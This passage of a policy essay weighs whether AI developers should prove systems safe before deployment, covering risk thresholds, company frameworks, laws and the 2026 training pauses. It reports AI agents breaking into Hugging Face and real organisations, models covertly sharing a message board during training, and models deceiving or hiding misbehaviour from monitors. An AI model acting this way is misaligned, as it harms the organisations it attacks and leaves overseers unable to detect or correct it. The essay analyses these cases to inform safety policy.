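It concludes that developers must show a dangerous system to be safe before they build or use it. Irreversibility alone would not justify this conclusion. No one could undo a full nuclear war, but governments have learned from false alarms without having one. Trial and error can still work if milder failures come first, people act on them, and the remedies also work on the next system. The argument therefore holds only if warnings are inadequate or lessons don't carry over.

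Supporters of gradual deployment think it can avoid both problems. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, dangerous behaviour should first appear in a model too weak to do lasting harm, and developers can study the near misses. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) are less confident, pointing out that AI abilities may improve suddenly, that models might hide what they can do, and that competition rewards speed. The events of 2025 and 2026 give each side some support.

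#### Whether a loss could be permanent

By early December 2026, no AI failure had come close to causing an irrecoverable loss. The agents that broke into Hugging Face hurt no one and did little economic damage. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that more capable agents with similar motives could have caused a catastrophe. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

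That would be one of the most expensive accidents in history, but people could probably disconnect machines and rebuild them. The argument that a loss could be permanent depends on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet. A system much better than its overseers at hacking, persuasion and planning might stop them from correcting it. This is plausible enough to plan for, but nobody could test it safely at full scale.

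#### Whether warnings come in time

The past year produced many warnings. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched its own records and found similar cases, and both companies changed their tests. These warnings are evidence against the idea that the first sign of trouble would be a catastrophe.

It is weaker evidence that people will notice in time. Mowshowitz reports in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had access to what amounted to a shared message board during months of training, and that the company detected this only after the breach. Anthropic discovered in July that Claude had been breaking into real organisations since April. These delays did not lead to disaster, mainly because the agents weren't capable of causing one.

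Delays of a few months also matter more as development speeds up. The research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. By the time a company has found a warning, explained it and changed its training, it may already be using a more capable model.

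Models that can hide their misbehaviour would make the problem worse. Kasneci and Kasneci cite experiments in which models appeared to deceive people strategically under controlled pressure. If a model learned to misbehave only when nobody could detect it, people would report fewer incidents, and its record would look like a safe model's.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV that the head of one AI company, whom he did not name, had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case because it would make governments regulate AI. Anyone relying on a disaster to bring about regulation needs the first one to be big enough to frighten governments but small enough to survive, and has no way to control its size.

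#### Whether the lessons carry over

Amodei's September essay contains evidence for both sides. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because that year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. In his view, using them to learn about the dangers of later models would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. But he considers current models a "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well. If Amodei is right about 2023, lessons fail to carry over when the gap between models is large enough, and developers may not know in advance how large the next gap will be.

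Lessons about running tests should carry over to new models more reliably than corrections to a model's behaviour. But even if each model differs only slightly from the last, one might eventually be able to prevent people from correcting it. Earlier models' good behaviour would be poor evidence of what this one would do, because none of them could have prevented correction. Learning from incidents therefore suits today's systems much better than it would suit a model with that ability. Since nobody knows which model will be the first to have it, the stricter standard has to apply some way before that model arrives.

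### What delay costs

Bostrom has more recently compared building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to the choice facing a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have risky surgery, and has rejected the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient is in danger without the operation too, and people are already dying of diseases that AI might help to cure.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of about 8 billion. Suppose, generously, that advanced AI would immediately halve the number of deaths:

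1. Each year of delay would cost 30 million lives.
2. Each percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths.
3. A year's delay would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

If the risk is 10 per cent, a one-year delay has to remove only about a twenty-fifth of it to be justified. If the risk is one in a million, removing all of it would justify a delay of little more than two hours. The calculation includes only people alive today, and counting future generations would justify much longer delays. Even so, people who disagree only about the probability can reach opposite conclusions.

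The delay must also reduce the risk. Amodei believes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce it if developers spent the time on safety research. If they spent it planning a faster model, the world would suffer the losses caused by waiting with little reduction in risk.

### How companies and laws set limits

AI companies' safety policies mostly depend on what a model can do. A developer names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If the model has the ability, the developer must add certain safeguards before going further. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts this approach with aviation and British nuclear power, where regulators use numerical limits.

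A capability threshold marks where a danger begins, but not how much of it remains after safeguards are applied. Suppose that 1,000 people a year seek a model's help with a weapon, and that 1 in 1,000 of those who get help would carry out a successful attack. Two developers could both truthfully say that they have safeguards, even if one stops 99.9 per cent of these people, leaving about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year, and the other stops 99 per cent, leaving about a 1 in 100 chance.

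Some companies also judge a model by how much risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is available. But if ten companies in turn each raise the existing risk by only 10 per cent, the total rises to 2.6 times its original level.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies against practices from aviation, nuclear power and other industries. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining the risk it would tolerate. A full score required stating both a probability and a severity. Many companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, or wrote that they "may consider" a pause. The researchers scored written commitments, so a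 company could be more or less careful in practice than its policy suggests. Companies may have improved their policies since 2025.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign its safety chapter to set their own criteria for accepting a risk. They normally define measurable levels of risk based on a model's capabilities, including at least one level that the model has not reached, and they must allow a safety margin. They may add estimates of probability, but the code sets no maximum probability. California's and New York's laws define a catastrophe by its size and also set no maximum probability.

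California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own published policy. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make them vague. If a company published a probability, prosecutors could test it, whereas they would find it much harder to prove that a rival had broken a promise to keep risks "acceptable". A common limit set by law would remove the disadvantage of being specific.

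### Russell's limit

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell reasons that if people accept a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, they should accept a chance of extinction no higher than one in 100 million to one in a billion. Koch reports a version of this argument that uses one in a million for a meltdown and one in 100 million for extinction. Russell wants developers to prove, before they release a product, that the risk of losing control is below such a threshold.

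The nuclear comparison is loose, because the NRC's benchmark for severe core damage, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, is 100 to 1,000 times more lenient than the figures Russell starts from. But the case for some strict limit does not depend on that comparison. The same article gives company leaders' estimates of the chance that AI will cause catastrophic harm to humanity: 25 per cent from Amodei, 20 per cent from Elon Musk and 10 per cent from Google's Sundar Pichai. If that harm were everyone's death, 10 per cent spread over a decade would be about 1 in 100 a year. Britain's limit for a risk imposed on one member of the public is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 10,000 times more lenient than Russell's limit. The risk from AI would still be 100 times higher than the British limit.

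These estimates are opinions, and "catastrophic" may include disasters that most people would survive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build the technology. The risk of an airliner crash also depends on what designers and mechanics do, and regulators still limit it. Developers could estimate the risk of a particular plan, and revise the estimate if the plan changes.

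### Compton's limit

Writers on AI risk often cite an earlier limit, from the American project to build an atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion could start nuclear fusion in the air's nitrogen and ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had decided to proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million.

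The story is doubtful. That figure comes from Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Buck's number as slightly less than one in three million, which is about nine times stricter. Nautilus notes that many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had never been any chance of igniting the air.

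Bethe had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's first calculations. Teller and two colleagues later worked through the problem in detail and concluded that the air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, however hot the explosion. This argument reassured the physicists, and the famous probability may have played no part in the decision.

Such an argument can still contain a mistake. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, released about two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. The physicists of 1945 could at least calculate how far they were from disaster, whereas AI developers have no comparable theory of how far a model is from escaping control.

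### Whether anyone could check a probability

Nobody could confirm Russell's limit by observation, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk of extinction is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million years without an extinction. A probabilistic risk assessment of a new kind of AI system would leave out many of the ways control could fail, and most of its probabilities would be guesses. Requiring developers to prove they meet the limit would therefore, for now, amount to a ban on the most capable systems. Some supporters of the limit would welcome that, but they should defend the requirement as a ban.

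Regulators could verify limits on precursors much more easily. Claude broke into real systems in about 1 in 23,500 of the test runs that Anthropic checked in July. If a regulator required fewer than one such event in a million runs, about three million runs without one would show this with 95 per cent confidence. Anthropic has already searched far more transcripts than that. The result would not measure the chance of catastrophe, and it would be worth little if a model could hide what it had done. But outsiders could check it, and a company that failed would have a clear reason to stop.

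They would need access to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the promise but says the companies have not fully kept it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

### A public that nobody has asked

Astronauts give informed consent to the high risks NASA allows. Most people an AI catastrophe would kill have had no such choice. They can't inspect the models, and people who never used AI would face the same danger as the engineers who built it.

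Bostrom's heart patient also decides whether to have the operation. People in different situations might reasonably decide differently about AI. Someone with a terminal illness could gain a lot from faster medical research, while a healthy 20-year-old has many more years to lose. Developers and their investors would get an unusually large share of the profits, so they have a reason to accept more risk than either.

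Since billions of people can't each have a veto, governments have to decide for them. Russell asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. A decision by an elected legislature would be much better than a decision by a few companies, but American voters can't consent on behalf of people in India or Kenya. An international agreement would come closer to consent for a risk that crosses every border, though some of the governments signing it would be unelected.

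### The pauses of 2026

In late July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that automated AI research could advance faster than people could understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they were asking to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

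Two companies then slowed some of their own work. OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August. OpenAI's leaders later referred to a pause in September, which may be the same one. On 30 November Amodei announced several measures at Anthropic and proposed a law:

| Measure | Length | Who can end or extend it |
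|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in frontier training | Not fixed in advance | OpenAI |
| Delay to pretraining, the first stage of training, of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic |
| Hold on general release of Anthropic's new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse | Anthropic |
| Wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days, with safety research exempt | Anthropic |
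| The same kind of wait, required of all frontier developers by law | 60 to 90 days | A government agency could extend it |

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Developers increasingly use AI models to build better models, and the wait would give people time to study each model before it speeds up work on the next. He opposes a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

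The waiting period after each new AI model would give less extra time than Amodei has said is needed. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using a forecasting model, that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. At the ratio for the 60-day wait, a one-year delay would need a wait of almost six months after each model. These results depend on the forecasting model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, which are very uncertain.

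### Too much or too little

Some critics think Amodei's plan gives governments too much power. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the regulator would be a single point of failure and that large companies would write rules to keep out competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made a similar charge in 2025, accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture" based on fear. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders were sincere. But a sincere proposal can still favour the company that makes it. A waiting period would mostly burden the leading developers, but expensive audits could be harder on a newcomer.

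Others think the plan does far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver needs to stop. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely, but does not explain why he believes it can, or why the company would notice if it could not.

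Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* adds that outsiders can't verify the delay, because only Anthropic knows its original schedule. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, and it released new models in September and November. These are fair reasons to doubt that the delay cost the company much, but they don't show that it was useless. Extra weeks spent protecting a model from theft can reduce that risk even if the announcement also helps the company's reputation.

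A company that slows down alone also gives its rivals a chance to overtake it. Russell told Fortune (2026) that he believes the heads of the main AI companies all want to "disarm", but that if they did, competitors would take their place and investors would remove them. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An American law would deal with competition among American developers, but not with competition from Chinese ones.

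Amodei and OpenAI's leaders have also suggested checkpoints. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, under Amodei's scheme a developer whose model reached a defined level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before continuing. OpenAI's proposal, described in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, would also limit how far AI may surpass human abilities and raise the limit as safety methods improve. Its first checkpoint would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

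Checkpoints resemble the stopping rules that could have grounded the Shuttle more than a fixed delay does, because they depend on what developers can show rather than on how long they have waited. They also don't require agreement on a probability of extinction. But NASA repeatedly waived its launch constraint on the Shuttle's boosters, and an AI company could likewise waive a checkpoint it controls. To prevent that, developers and governments would have to agree on the required evidence before they see a model's results, and give someone outside the company the power to refuse approval.
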